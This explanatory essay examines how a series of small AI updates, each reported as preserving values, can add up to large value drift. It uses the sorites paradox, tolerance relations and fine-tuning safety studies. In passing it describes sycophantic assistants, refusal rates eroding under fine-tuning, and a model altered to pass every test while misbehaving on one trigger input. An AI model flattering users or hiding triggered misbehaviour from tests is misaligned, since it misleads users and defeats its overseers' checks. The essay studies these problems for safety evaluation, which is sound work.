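# Small Value-Preserving Updates and Large Value Change in AI: Non-Transitivity and the Sorites Paradox

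## What does it mean to say that an update preserved an AI's values?

An AI system can come to have very different values through a long series of updates, none of which changes its values by much. Suppose a company updates an assistant once a month. Before each release, it runs the new version through 1,000 test conversations in which the user hopes for good news and the honest answer is bad news, and it counts how often the assistant gives the honest answer. Version 1 does so in 90 per cent of the conversations. The company regards a change of up to three percentage points per update as immaterial, and every update lowers the figure by two points. The company therefore writes "no material change in values" in every release note, and by its own standard this is true each time. Version 30 gives the honest answer in 32 per cent of the conversations. Someone who relied on version 1 for frank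 advice and came back 29 updates later would find an assistant that mostly tells people what they want to hear.

The company is imaginary, and real figures would be less tidy, with some updates pushing the number up and others down. But in any series of release notes, each note compares two neighbouring versions, and a reader who has seen 29 of them will naturally infer that the last version preserves the values of the first. Whether that is a fair reading depends on what "preserved" means.

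### Updates

An update is any change to a deployed AI system that can alter its behaviour. This includes retraining and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples). It also includes revising the system prompt, the standing instruction that an operator places before every conversation, even if the model itself is unchanged.

Updates of these kinds are frequent. In a 2025 account of one that went wrong, OpenAI reported making five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. They focused on personality and helpfulness, and each involved new post-training, the stage of training that shapes how a model responds to people. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a system prompt update on January 22, 2026 that made the default personality of a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational. Less than three weeks later, the company updated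 the same model again to give it a more measured tone and clearer answers to requests for advice. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the result as "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). Neither announcement was about values. But how an assistant words its advice is closely related to what it prioritizes when advising, and only testing can show whether a change in wording has also changed those priorities.

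Release notes also leave out a lot. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list the parts of a hosted system that can change while its public name stays the same, including the weights (the numbers learned in training), system prompts, misuse filters, text-generation settings and hardware. In April 2025, for example, users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced the problem to a training update and withdrew it within days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, and researchers who had tested it shortly before could not tell whether their findings still applied.

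To find out how stable such names are, the two researchers sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months in 2026 and recorded the code that OpenAI attached to each response to identify its configuration. Across 69,600 responses, every name returned more than one code. The most stable was a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, a kind of version that researchers treat as frozen, and it returned 37 different codes. This is weak evidence about values, or even about behaviour, because OpenAI does not document exactly what the code tracks, and a new code may reflect only different hardware. It does show that a numbered version is a simplification. A claim about "version 12" covers every configuration that ran under that number, and it is safe only if the differences among them don't affect the test results.

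### Values, and what tests show of them

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, define a large language model's values as the latent and stable preference structure reflected in its subjective judgments across diverse contexts. Speaking of an AI system's values in this sense does not credit it with feelings or convictions. The system's value profile is the set of its stable tendencies to favour, refuse or weigh things, as far as tests can measure them. The imaginary company measures one such tendency, candour when it is unwelcome, but a fuller profile would include many.

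The word "stable" is needed because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o and another model, DeepSeek-V3, predict emojis for short texts at a low randomness setting. On more than half of the questions, five runs produced inconsistent answers. A profile therefore has to summarise many answers, so the team put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and treated the results as a distribution, with a centre and a spread. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how values change during post-training, defines values in a similar way. A stance is the position a model takes in one answer. A model's value on a topic is a list of probabilities, one for each possible stance, averaged over prompts about that topic. For example, a model has a pro-immigration value if its average probability of answering in favour of immigration is high.

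Both definitions treat values as something behind a model's answers, which researchers must infer from those answers. The inference can go wrong, and the clearest sign is that different tests of the same model can yield different profiles. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 model configurations on 5,144 situations in several formats. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs, and wrote their own answers. In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it had to choose between pairs, a different response won all eight comparisons. Its written answer focused on legal options, safety and regaining control.

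Across the 17 configurations with complete data, the team compared the rankings of ten basic values, such as benevolence and security, that each format produced. The typical rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.73 between ratings and choices but only 0.43 between ratings and free answers. These comparisons are exploratory because too few free answers could be scored to meet the standard the team had set in advance. Even so, they are evidence against reporting a single profile per model without naming the test used. A new version could match the old one on ratings but differ in what it writes when given no options.

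A system's stated values are another thing an update could preserve. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, and some stated values appeared very regularly from the first prompt to the last. According to the paper, this stability does not by itself guarantee matching behaviour.

A developer can therefore say that the tests found no change in the AI's values, but not that the values did not change, because the tests may miss some changes. The more they miss, the further claiming that the values were preserved goes beyond the evidence.

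### Sameness and closeness

Even if the tests were perfect, so that we knew every version's profile, it would still be ambiguous to say that two versions have the same values. A few terms from logic make the ambiguity clear.

A relation is reflexive if everything stands in it to itself. It is symmetric if, whenever A stands in it to B, B stands in it to A. It is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. A relation that meets all three conditions, such as having the same birthday, is an equivalence relation. Ann has the same birthday as herself; if she shares Ben's birthday, he shares hers; and if Ben also shares Cara's, then Ann and Cara share one too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) explains that an equivalence relation divides the things it applies to into classes that do not overlap, as birthdays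 sort a crowd into at most 366 groups. An equivalence relation need not be strict identity, since identical things cannot differ in any respect, while two people with the same birthday differ in many.

Living near someone is not a transitive relation. Say that two people live near each other if their homes are at most a kilometre apart. Everyone lives near themselves, and if Ann lives near Ben, then Ben lives near Ann. But suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara live along one straight road, with Ben's home 800 metres past Ann's and Cara's 800 metres past Ben's. Then Ann lives near Ben and Ben lives near Cara, but Ann does not live near Cara, because their homes are 1,600 metres apart.

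| Relation | Reflexive | Symmetric | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| has the same birthday as | yes | yes | yes |
| is at least as tall as | yes | no | yes |
| lives within a kilometre of | yes | yes | no |
| has exactly the same value profile as | yes | yes | yes |
| has a value profile close enough to that of | yes | yes | no |

Write v(A) for the value profile of version A. A developer who says that an update from A to B preserved the AI's values can report only that the distance between v(A) and v(B) is within some chosen limit. Testers can't use "same values" to mean v(A) = v(B), because almost any update will move some figure slightly, and chance variation in the answers would produce small differences even if the update did nothing. Equality is an equivalence relation, like "has the same birthday as", but being within a limit is like "lives near", which is not transitive. In the opening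 example, the limit is three percentage points, and versions 1, 2 and 3 score 90, 88 and 86. Each update stays within the limit, but version 3 is four points from version 1, which exceeds it.

Each release note in the example reports that a version is close to the one before it. If each version's profile is close enough to its predecessor's, the series has stepwise preservation, and the notes together show no more than that. Readers can easily take the phrase "no material change" to mean more, because people ordinarily treat "staying the same" as transitive.

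### Model identity as a convention

The same gap affects the question of whether an updated model is still the same model. Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that model identity is a convention, not a property of the trained system. When a model's performance declines, its owners retrain it and assume that the result is the old system "updated rather than replaced". Glukhov holds that this assumption, like any comparison of models across retraining, presupposes an equivalence relation, a rarely stated rule for which differences count.

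Glukhov considers whether behaviour or internal structure could supply a ready-made rule for when two models are the same. Under a behavioural rule, two models are the same if they give the same output for every input. But tests cover only a finite part of the possible inputs, so they can show that two models differ but not that they are the same. Someone could even alter a model so that it passes every known test and misbehaves in response to one particular input. A rule based on internal structure has the opposite problem, because it can separate models that behave identically. In a simple neural network, one can swap units within a layer, along with their connections, without changing any output. Comparing raw weights would then count two models where comparing behaviour would count one. Careful records of the training process do not settle the matter either, because someone must still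 decide when two training runs produced the same system.

The point about finite tests also applies to values, but less strictly. A value profile is a statistical summary, so a large and varied set of prompts can give good grounds for thinking that two profiles are close on prompts of that kind, but not on prompts of a different kind. One changed answer does not show that the profile has changed, because the same model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. A tester needs enough repetitions to tell a shift from noise.

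Glukhov would let developers keep comparing models but asks them to say what they mean by "same". One option is to set "behavioral tolerances", margins within which two models count as the same. A retrained model might then be the same under the behavioural tolerances and different under a structural criterion, which Glukhov takes to suggest a "hierarchy of equivalence relations". Glukhov does not address the problem that a margin does not yield an equivalence relation. With a margin of three points, a model scoring 88 counts as the same as one scoring 90 and one scoring 86, but those two count as different from each other. A developer could follow the advice, publish that margin, and still be unable to say whether version 30 is the same model as version 1 or a replacement for it.

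Glukhov also mentions partitions, which would work better here. The company could sort versions into bands by candour, such as 80 to 89 per cent and 90 to 100 per cent, and count two versions as the same if they fall in the same band. This is an equivalence relation, so it is transitive. But versions 1 and 2, two points apart, now count as different, while versions 2 and 6, eight points apart, count as the same. Over a long enough series of versions, a developer cannot have both transitivity and a rule under which small differences never matter.

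### One version or two

"The update preserved the assistant's values" can also mean that the new version still has the values its developer intends. This is a property of one version, whereas having the same values is a relation between two. A tester can therefore check for the intended values with only the new version and a standard, but checking for the same values also requires an earlier version, and choosing which one to use is a separate problem.

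Matching the previous version's values is different from matching the intended values. If version 1 was too eager to please and version 2 corrects this, the update changed the model's values but brought them closer to the intended ones. If version 2 keeps the fault, the two versions match, but both fall short of what was intended. The standard can also change. OpenAI publishes its intentions in a document called the Model Spec, and on August 18, 2026 it revised the document to clarify, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Such a revision can change whether a model meets the standard even if the model stays the same.

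Whether an update preserved an AI's values still bears on whether the AI has the intended values. If version 1 has the intended values and version 2 has exactly the same values, then version 2 has the intended values too. If their values are only close enough, this is no longer guaranteed, because version 1 could fall just inside the range of intended values and version 2 just outside it. Yet it is hard to believe that a two-point change in candour could ever move an AI out of that range.

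That thought leads to an old puzzle. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. But if we repeat this reasoning one grain at a time, we conclude that a million grains do not make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and traces the puzzle's name to *soros*, the Greek word for a heap.

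Philosophers call a word such as "heap" tolerant if a small enough difference never affects whether it applies to a thing. "Has the intended values" looks like a tolerant phrase in this sense. Glukhov uses "tolerance" differently, to mean a permitted difference between two models.

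## How can every update preserve the values when the whole series does not?

Small changes can add up to a large one when they go in the same direction, so a developer who checks only the size of each change cannot tell whether they are adding up. For example, if two updates each lower a refusal rate by two percentage points, the rate ends up four points lower, but if the second update raises it by two points instead, the rate returns to where it started.

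### What thirty passes guarantee

Write d(A, B) for the distance between the value profiles of versions A and B, and e for the largest distance at which a developer still counts the values as preserved. An update from A to B passes if d(A, B) is at most e. A measure of distance normally meets three conditions. It is zero only between identical profiles, it is the same in both directions, and it satisfies the triangle inequality:

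d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

In words, going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly.

Now number the versions from 0, so that version n is the result of n updates. If every update passes, version 1 is at most e from version 0. Version 2 is at most e from version 1, so by the triangle inequality it is at most 2e from version 0. Repeating the step gives 3e for version 3 and, in general:

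d(version 0, version n) ≤ n × e

Even if all n updates pass, the final profile can be as far as n × e from the original, because every update may move it by e in the same direction.

Suppose version 0 of an assistant refuses 98 per cent of a set of dangerous requests, each update lowers the figure by one point, and the developer tolerates a change of up to two points per update. Every update passes. Version 2, at 96 per cent, is still within two points of version 0, but version 3, at 95 per cent, is not, and version 30 refuses only 68 per cent. Each of the thirty updates could have lowered the figure by two points and still passed, so the passes alone guarantee only that version 30 refuses at least 38 per cent of the requests.

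A developer could try to solve the problem by lowering e. To guarantee that thirty updates together stay within two points, each would have to stay within a fifteenth of a point. The developer would need to know in advance how many updates there will be and have tests fine enough to measure such differences.

A profile usually covers many tendencies, so the developer must also decide how to combine them into one distance. Suppose a single update makes one of 50 tendencies fall from 100 per cent to zero and leaves the other 49 unchanged. If d is the average change, it is only two points. If d is the largest change in any one tendency, it is 100 points, and the update fails by a wide margin. Using the largest change is therefore safer for a single update. But both distances satisfy the triangle inequality, which limits the total change over n updates to n × e, and the total can reach that limit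 under either one.

### Three ways for changes to accumulate

How close a series comes to the n × e ceiling depends on how its changes relate to one another. Three simple patterns give very different totals, even if every update makes a new change of the same size.

In steady drift, every change has the same direction, as in the refusal example. The total grows in proportion to n.

In the second pattern, each change has a random direction, independent of the earlier ones, so some changes cancel others. The square of the total distance equals the sum of the squares of the individual changes, plus twice the dot product of every pair of changes. Because the directions are independent, these products are negative as often as positive and average out to zero. With n changes of size s, the average squared distance is therefore n × s², and the typical distance is s times the square root of n, so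 four times as many updates take the profile only about twice as far.

In the third pattern, training also pulls the values back towards where they started, perhaps because the developer includes the same examples of intended behaviour in every round. Suppose each round keeps a fraction r of the existing distance from the starting values and then adds at most e of new change. After n rounds the distance is at most e × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹), which stays below e/(1 − r) however many rounds there are.

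The table gives the distance from version 0, in percentage points, when each update makes a new change of one point. In the last column, each update keeps 90 per cent of the earlier distance, and all the new changes are in the same direction.

| Updates | Steady drift | Random directions (typical) | Pull back towards the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| 90 | 90 | 9.5 | 10.0 |

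Every update in the table is within a two-point tolerance. Passing at every step therefore allows a large total change in values but does not guarantee one. Someone who knows only that all 90 updates passed cannot tell whether the total is 90 points or 10, and would have to measure a real series to find out which pattern it follows.

Even the milder patterns usually end outside the tolerance. If a rate starts near 50 per cent and each update moves it one point up or down at random, the chance that version 30 is more than two points from version 0 is about 58 per cent. A pull back towards version 0 limits the total distance, but the limit is larger than the tolerance for a single update. If that tolerance is e and each update keeps a fraction r of the earlier distance, the limit is e/(1 − r), which is more than e unless r is zero. With a tolerance of two points, the limit is 4 points if each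 update keeps half of the earlier distance and 20 points if it keeps 90 per cent. If each update keeps 99 per cent, the limit is 200 points, which has no effect because a percentage cannot move more than 100 points.

Real series may also mix the patterns, which makes drift easy to miss early on. Suppose each update adds a random change of one point and a steady fall of a fifth of a point. Over the first few updates, the random part is larger, so the record looks like noise. After 25 updates, the two parts are about equal, at 5 points each. After 100, the steady part has contributed 20 points and the random part typically 10.

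### A measure without the triangle inequality

The n × e ceiling holds only if the measure of change satisfies the triangle inequality. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, one of the most common measures in machine learning, does not satisfy it. The KL divergence compares two probability distributions, such as the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to possible answers. Each outcome contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities under the first distribution. It is zero if the distributions are identical, and swapping them can change its value.

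*Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an exact formula for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two normal distributions (bell curves). If both distributions have a variance of 1, the divergence is half the square of the difference between their means.

Suppose each version's scores on a scale of caution follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and every update lowers the mean by 0.1. The KL divergence between two versions is then half the squared difference between their means. For neighbouring versions this is 0.005, and their curves almost coincide. After 100 updates the mean has fallen by 10, and the first and last curves hardly overlap. The divergence between them is 50, which is 10,000 times that of a single update. A developer who added up the divergences of the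 100 updates would get 0.5, which is 100 times too small.

The reason is that KL divergence here behaves like a squared distance, so that doubling the difference between the means quadruples the divergence. Xiao and colleagues show that small steps between normal distributions can add up in much the same way even if the variances differ. They worked out the largest possible divergence between the first and third of three normal distributions, given the divergences ε₁ and ε₂ of the two steps. For small steps it is approximately:

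ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂)

This is the square of √ε₁ + √ε₂. If both steps have the same small divergence, the divergence from start to end can be about four times that of one step, while the triangle inequality would allow at most twice. For example, two steps of 0.001 can reach 0.0041. The factor is bigger for larger steps, and two steps of 1 can reach 8.14.

This matters for safety guarantees in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. An earlier paper, *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021), proved a looser ceiling of about eight times the divergence of one small step. Xiao and colleagues say that other researchers used that ceiling to extend a safety guarantee from one training step to several, and that the new result halves the allowance those researchers have to make. The new ceiling can't be lowered further,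 because some normal distributions reach it. No such ceiling exists for distributions of other shapes, so two small divergences can produce an arbitrarily large total.

A limit on the KL divergence of each update may still be a good limit on that update, but it is a mistake to add the divergences together. In the example with the shifting mean, a developer could instead add their square roots and square the sum, which gives the correct figure of 50.

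### No significant difference

A developer may set no fixed tolerance and report only that the tests found no significant difference between a version and the one before it. This relation is not transitive either.

Suppose testers give each version 200 dangerous requests, and the refusal rate again starts at 98 per cent and falls by one point per update. Assume for simplicity that the measured rates equal the true ones. Version 0 then refuses 196 requests and version 1 refuses 194. The usual test for comparing two proportions measures the difference in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone. A difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. The first fall is about 0.6 standard errors, and each of the next nine is smaller still, so the developer can report "no significant difference" after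 each of the ten updates. But version 10 refuses only 176 requests, which differs from version 0 by 3.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

With 200 requests per version, even the three-point fall from version 0 to version 3 is not significant, although it exceeds the two-point tolerance. With about 1,900 requests per version, a one-point fall from 98 per cent would just reach significance, but a half-point fall would not, and enough half-point falls would add up to a significant one. To keep the total fall over thirty updates within two points, each update could lower the score by only a fifteenth of a point on average, and testers would need about 340,000 requests per version to detect a fall that small.

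According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neighbouring items in a sorites series are either indiscriminable or only slightly different. In a series of AI updates, testers may be unable to tell two neighbouring versions apart, or they may measure a difference that the developer considers too small to matter.

### Semiorders

Economists met the same problem in the theory of preference, which generally treated indifference as transitive. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) dropped this assumption because people cannot tell very similar options apart.

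In *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, Suzuki (2010) recounts Luce's best-known example, in which someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The first of 401 cups contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. The drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but prefers the first to the last.

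Luce called the kind of ordering that fits such a person a semiorder. The idea is to give every option a number u for its value to the person, and to fix a threshold δ, the smallest difference that matters. The person prefers x to y if u(x) is greater than u(y) + δ, and is indifferent if neither option beats the other by more than δ. Suzuki sets out a theorem by Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes, which states exactly when preferences over a finite set of options fit this description. They must meet three conditions:

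- The person never prefers an option to itself.
- If the person prefers w to x and y to z, then the person also prefers w to z or y to x.
- If the person prefers w to x and x to y, then for any further option z, the person prefers w to z or z to y.

The same structure describes a tolerance for updates. Here u is a version's refusal rate, δ is the two-point tolerance, and "x refuses clearly more often than y" replaces "prefers x to y". Unlike "close enough", this relation is transitive. If A's rate is more than two points above B's, and B's is more than two points above C's, then A's is more than four points above C's. So if every comparison in a series fails in the same direction, the first and last versions must differ by more than the tolerance, but passing every comparison doesn't show that they are within it.

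Comparisons with a third version can also reveal differences that a direct comparison misses. In the refusal example, versions 0 and 1 are within the tolerance of each other. But version 0, at 98 per cent, is above version 3, at 95, by more than the tolerance, while version 1, at 97, is not. Versions 0 and 1 therefore cannot have the same refusal rate. Someone could work this out from a list of which pairs passed and which failed, without seeing the percentages.

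### Can a transitive relation be recovered?

One way to get a transitive relation back is to count two versions as having the same values if they are close enough to exactly the same versions. This is an equivalence relation, but it is too strict for a series that drifts steadily. For example, if the tolerance is two updates, version 0 is close enough to versions 0 through 2, version 1 to versions 0 through 3, and version 2 to versions 0 through 4. No two versions are close enough to exactly the same versions, so every update counts as a change in values, which the tolerance was meant to avoid.

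Under any other transitive relation, either version 30 has the same values as version 0, or at least one of the thirty updates changes the values.

The transitive closure takes the first option. The transitive closure of a relation is the smallest transitive relation that contains it. Here it relates two versions whenever a chain of versions connects them, each close enough to the next. Derek Parfit's notion of continuity between the stages of a person's life has this form. De Clercq and Horsten (2005), in *Closer*, count it as an advantage that the closure always exists and is unique. Its main drawback, they write, is that it "underwrites sorites reasoning". If we applied it to shades that look the same to us, orange and yellow would count as one colour, and eventually so would all colours. If we applied it to refusal rates, an assistant that refuses every dangerous request would count as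 having the same values as one that refuses none, provided that enough versions lay between them.

It also makes sameness depend on which versions exist. Suppose one assistant refuses 98 per cent of the requests and another refuses 95 per cent. If the tolerance is two points and there are no other assistants, they count as different. Then the developer releases a third assistant that refuses 96.5 per cent. It is within two points of both, so under the closure the first two now count as the same, although neither has changed.

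In *Operational Identity*, Case (2026) proves a result of this kind for record systems, such as a database that keeps successive versions of a legal rule. In Case's account, a system declares which kinds of revision preserve the identity of the thing recorded, and two records refer to the same thing if a chain of such revisions connects them. The system therefore treats three records with no recorded revisions between them as three separate things. If the history then gains two identity-preserving revisions, one from the first record to the third and one from the third to the second, all three records refer to one thing, although none of them has changed.

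The added history can change the result of an audit. Case's audit checks whether the software in use ever separates records that the declared rule treats as the same. Software that gives the three records three different identifiers passes before the extra history is added and fails afterwards. Case concludes that a pass holds only for the history that was audited, so auditors must repeat the audit when the history grows. The paper is about records, but the same reasoning applies to any developer who defines "the same values" by a chain of approved updates.

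Williamson (1990), in *Identity and Discrimination*, mainly develops the alternative, which is to count some of the small steps as changes. His method is to find an equivalence relation that relates only things that are close enough, and that could not relate any more of them without breaking this rule. In the refusal example, this means sorting the versions into groups in which no two differ by more than two points. Versions 0 to 5 could form the groups 0–2 and 3–5, or the groups 0, 1–3 and 4–5, since in either case no two groups can merge without breaking the rule. The two groupings count different updates as changes to the values.

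There are usually several such groupings, so Williamson considers a further requirement, the Minimality Constraint, to prefer those with the fewest groups. For versions 0 to 5, this selects the grouping 0–2 and 3–5. For the full series of 31 versions, it does not select a single grouping. A group can contain at most three versions, so the series needs at least 11 groups, and there are 66 ways to divide it into 11 such groups of consecutive versions.

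De Clercq and Horsten think that Williamson's options are too narrow. A transitive relation can depart from the original by adding pairs that were not close enough or by removing pairs that were. The closure only adds pairs, and Williamson's groupings only remove them. De Clercq and Horsten propose to allow both kinds of mistake and to look for the relation with the fewest mistakes overall. In their example, six of the ten possible pairs among five objects are close enough. The closure relates all ten pairs, which makes four mistakes. A grouping of Williamson's kind removes three close pairs, which makes three mistakes. A mixed solution adds one pair and removes one, which makes two.

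This method would put versions 0 to 3 of the refusal series in one group. Its only mistake would be to group versions 0 and 3, which are three points apart, whereas any grouping that respects the tolerance makes at least two mistakes. The bands of candour considered earlier also make both kinds of mistake, though they were not chosen to minimise mistakes. Fewer mistakes are not always better for a developer. If the tolerance marks the point at which a lower refusal rate becomes dangerous, wrongly counting two versions as the same is worse than wrongly counting them as different, so a method that gives both mistakes equal weight is the wrong one.

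New versions cause a further problem, because whether the first update preserved the values can depend on how many updates come after it. After two more one-point falls, the series has 33 versions and can be divided into 11 groups in only one way, which puts versions 0, 1 and 2 in the first group. After one more fall it needs 12 groups, and some of the 78 ways to form them separate version 0 from version 1. De Clercq and Horsten suggest that one might sometimes require existing groups to stay unchanged when new members are added. This would keep old verdicts stable but make the grouping depend on where the developer happened to start.

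Williamson considers two explanations of why several groupings can be equally good. One is that exactly one is correct, although we may never be able to tell which. The other is that there is no fact about which is correct. On the second view, two versions have the same values if every best grouping puts them together, and different values if every best grouping separates them. Otherwise it is indeterminate whether their values are the same. In the series of 31 versions, each of the thirty updates crosses from one group to the next in some of the 66 groupings and stays within a group in the others. If all 66 are equally good, then versions 0 and 30 determinately have different values, but for each update it is indeterminate whether the values were preserved.

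## Do real series of updates change values in this way?

The arithmetic shows how far an AI's values could move over a long series of updates, but finding out how far they actually move requires measurement. The puzzle rests on the assumptions that each update has a small effect and that the effects add up. A developer who relies on testing also assumes that testers would notice the accumulated change. Researchers have examined all three assumptions, though mostly on small models and over only a few updates.

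### A series of five updates

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on one specialist subject after another and measured its safety after each. The model dates from 2023 and is small by current standards. The subjects were medicine, law and computer code, with finance and science added in a longer run. The safety score, out of 100, averages measures of how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful its answers are, and how free they are of social bias.

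The team ran the series in several ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning, another mixed 10 per cent of safety examples into the training data for every subject, and a third used the team's own method, SafeAnchor. The table gives the average score over five runs.

| Training method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
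| Safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Mistral-7B-Instruct, a second model of similar size and age, started at 88.7. After the first three subjects, it scored 39.2 with ordinary fine-tuning and 82.6 with SafeAnchor.

Under ordinary fine-tuning, the changes clearly added up, whatever the order of the subjects. Llama's final score was between 40.5 and 44.9 across all six orders of medicine, law and code. But the steps are too big for this to be the kind of series the puzzle describes. The first three updates lowered the score by 13, 17 and 18 points, so a developer who compared each version only with the one before it would have seen the problem after the first update.

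These falls may have grown because of the subjects rather than their order, which is a simpler explanation than the compounding Guo and colleagues describe. Code came last of the three, and their analysis suggests that training on code interferes most with the parts of the model that matter for safety. This explanation would also fit the similar final scores in every order.

The SafeAnchor series is much closer to the puzzle. The largest fall from a single update was 2.7 points, so a developer with the three-point tolerance of the opening example would have approved all five updates. Together they lowered the score by 9.8 points, more than three times the tolerance. Repeated runs differed by about a point, so a fall of 1.8 points in a single run is hard to tell from chance, unlike the total fall of 9.8. The method made each update much safer, but it also made the remaining drift harder to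 see from one version to the next.

Mixing in safety examples slowed the fall, but each of the first three updates still lowered the score by about nine points. One might expect safety examples to pull a model back towards its starting values, but such a pull would make the fall level off, and there was no sign of this.

Guo and colleagues tested only five updates in a row, and they leave open what happens in longer series or in models with more than seven billion parameters. Their updates are also more like those a customer makes to adapt a finished model than those a developer makes to prepare a new release. A developer who repeats the full safety training before each release might get quite different results.

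### SafeAnchor's two reference points

Most of SafeAnchor's benefit comes from a restriction on training. The method estimates which directions of change in the trained weights most affect the model's behaviour on 500 safety examples, and it removes most of the movement in those directions from each training step. It estimates the directions again after each subject. This restriction alone raised Llama's score after three subjects from 43.6 to 82.4.

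Two further parts compare versions of the model, using different reference points. During training, a KL-divergence penalty discourages the new version from answering the safety examples differently from the previous version. After training, a monitor compares the new version's refusal rate on 200 harmful requests with that of the original model. If the rate has fallen by more than 5 per cent of its original value, the model gets a short round of extra safety training.

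The monitor is a fixed-baseline test, which compares every new version with one chosen reference version. The penalty, like a previous-version test, compares each new version only with the one it replaces, so it cannot undo earlier drift. If the second version refuses less often than the original, the penalty keeps the third version's behaviour close to the second's and even discourages a return to the original's.

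The monitor responds to accumulated drift, but only in the refusal rate. It triggered extra training in 3 of 15 cases, and the refusal rate recovered each time. Yet the overall safety score kept falling. It started at 91.4, so a 5 per cent tolerance sets a floor of 86.8, and the average score was below that after three subjects. The score probably kept falling because it also covers truthfulness and bias, while the monitor counts only refusals.

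In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the penalty added 1.3 points to the final score and the monitor added 1.5. These figures do not show which reference point is better, because the penalty and the monitor also differ in other ways. A fairer comparison would run the same penalty once with the previous version as the reference point and once with the original, but the team did not do this.

### Small in training, large in effect

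It is surprising that a round of medical training lowered safety by 13 points, because only a few directions of change among a model's billions of weights seem to matter much for safety. Training on an unrelated subject should miss those directions almost completely. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests why it may not.

Write θ* for the weights before fine-tuning, θ(t) for the weights after training for a time t, and g for the gradient, the direction in which the error on the new task rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. Near the start, the total movement is approximately:

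θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t g + (t²/2) ∇g g

The first term describes movement in a straight line. Suppose this movement has no component along the safety-sensitive directions. The second term describes how the path bends because the gradient changes as the weights move. If the path bends towards the sensitive directions, movement along them grows with t². Damage to safety grows with the square of that movement, and so with t⁴.

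Doubling the training time then multiplies the damage by 16. If training continues for ten equal rounds, the first round does one ten-thousandth of the total damage and the last does about a third. A developer who expected each round to do only as much damage as the one before would underestimate the damage.

This is a theorem about the early part of a single training run, and it depends on conditions that Springer and colleagues could only partly check. They confirmed that a few directions dominate in the models they studied. They did not measure the bending, because that takes too much computation, so the fourth-power law remains a prediction. The theorem also does not cover a series of updates with different aims. However, the theory implies that the sensitive directions change during training, and one of SafeAnchor's results fits this. Its final score was 5.1 points lower when the method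 did not re-estimate those directions after each subject.

The paper's experiments give more direct evidence that a small amount of training can have a large effect. The team fine-tuned two small models and had a third model rate their responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Training all of a model's weights on 100 mathematics problems raised the average rating from 1.24 to 3.42 for Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for Llama-3.2-3B. The choice of examples also mattered. Training the Llama model on 100 random examples from a general collection of instructions raised its average to 1.76. The team then used a technique for finding damaging examples in harmless data to pick 100 from the same collection, and training on those raised the average to 3.70.

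So a developer cannot infer from an update's small dataset or harmless subject that it barely changed a model's values. Springer and colleagues propose a score that uses the changes in a model's weights to estimate the damage, without any safety test. The score separated most of the damaging training sets from the harmless ones when training changed all the weights, but it did not work reliably for LoRA, a very common method that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Testing a model before an update does not guarantee that the update will be safe either. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows, using deliberately fragile models, that a model can pass every test of its answers and still become misaligned after one harmless training step.

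The developer therefore has to measure the effect of every update to know whether the puzzle's first assumption holds. None of this refutes the puzzle, which concerns updates whose effects are small.

### The method of training

The size of the effect also depends on how the developer trains the model. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four small models on mathematics and on programming, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it produces its own answers and receives a reward for those that pass an automatic check for correctness.

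The team then compared each trained model with its original on measures that included refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and power-seeking. Supervised fine-tuning changed the results by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and reinforcement learning by 1.5. Using a margin of five points, the team classified 18 of 60 measures as shifted after supervised fine-tuning and 3 of 60 after reinforcement learning.

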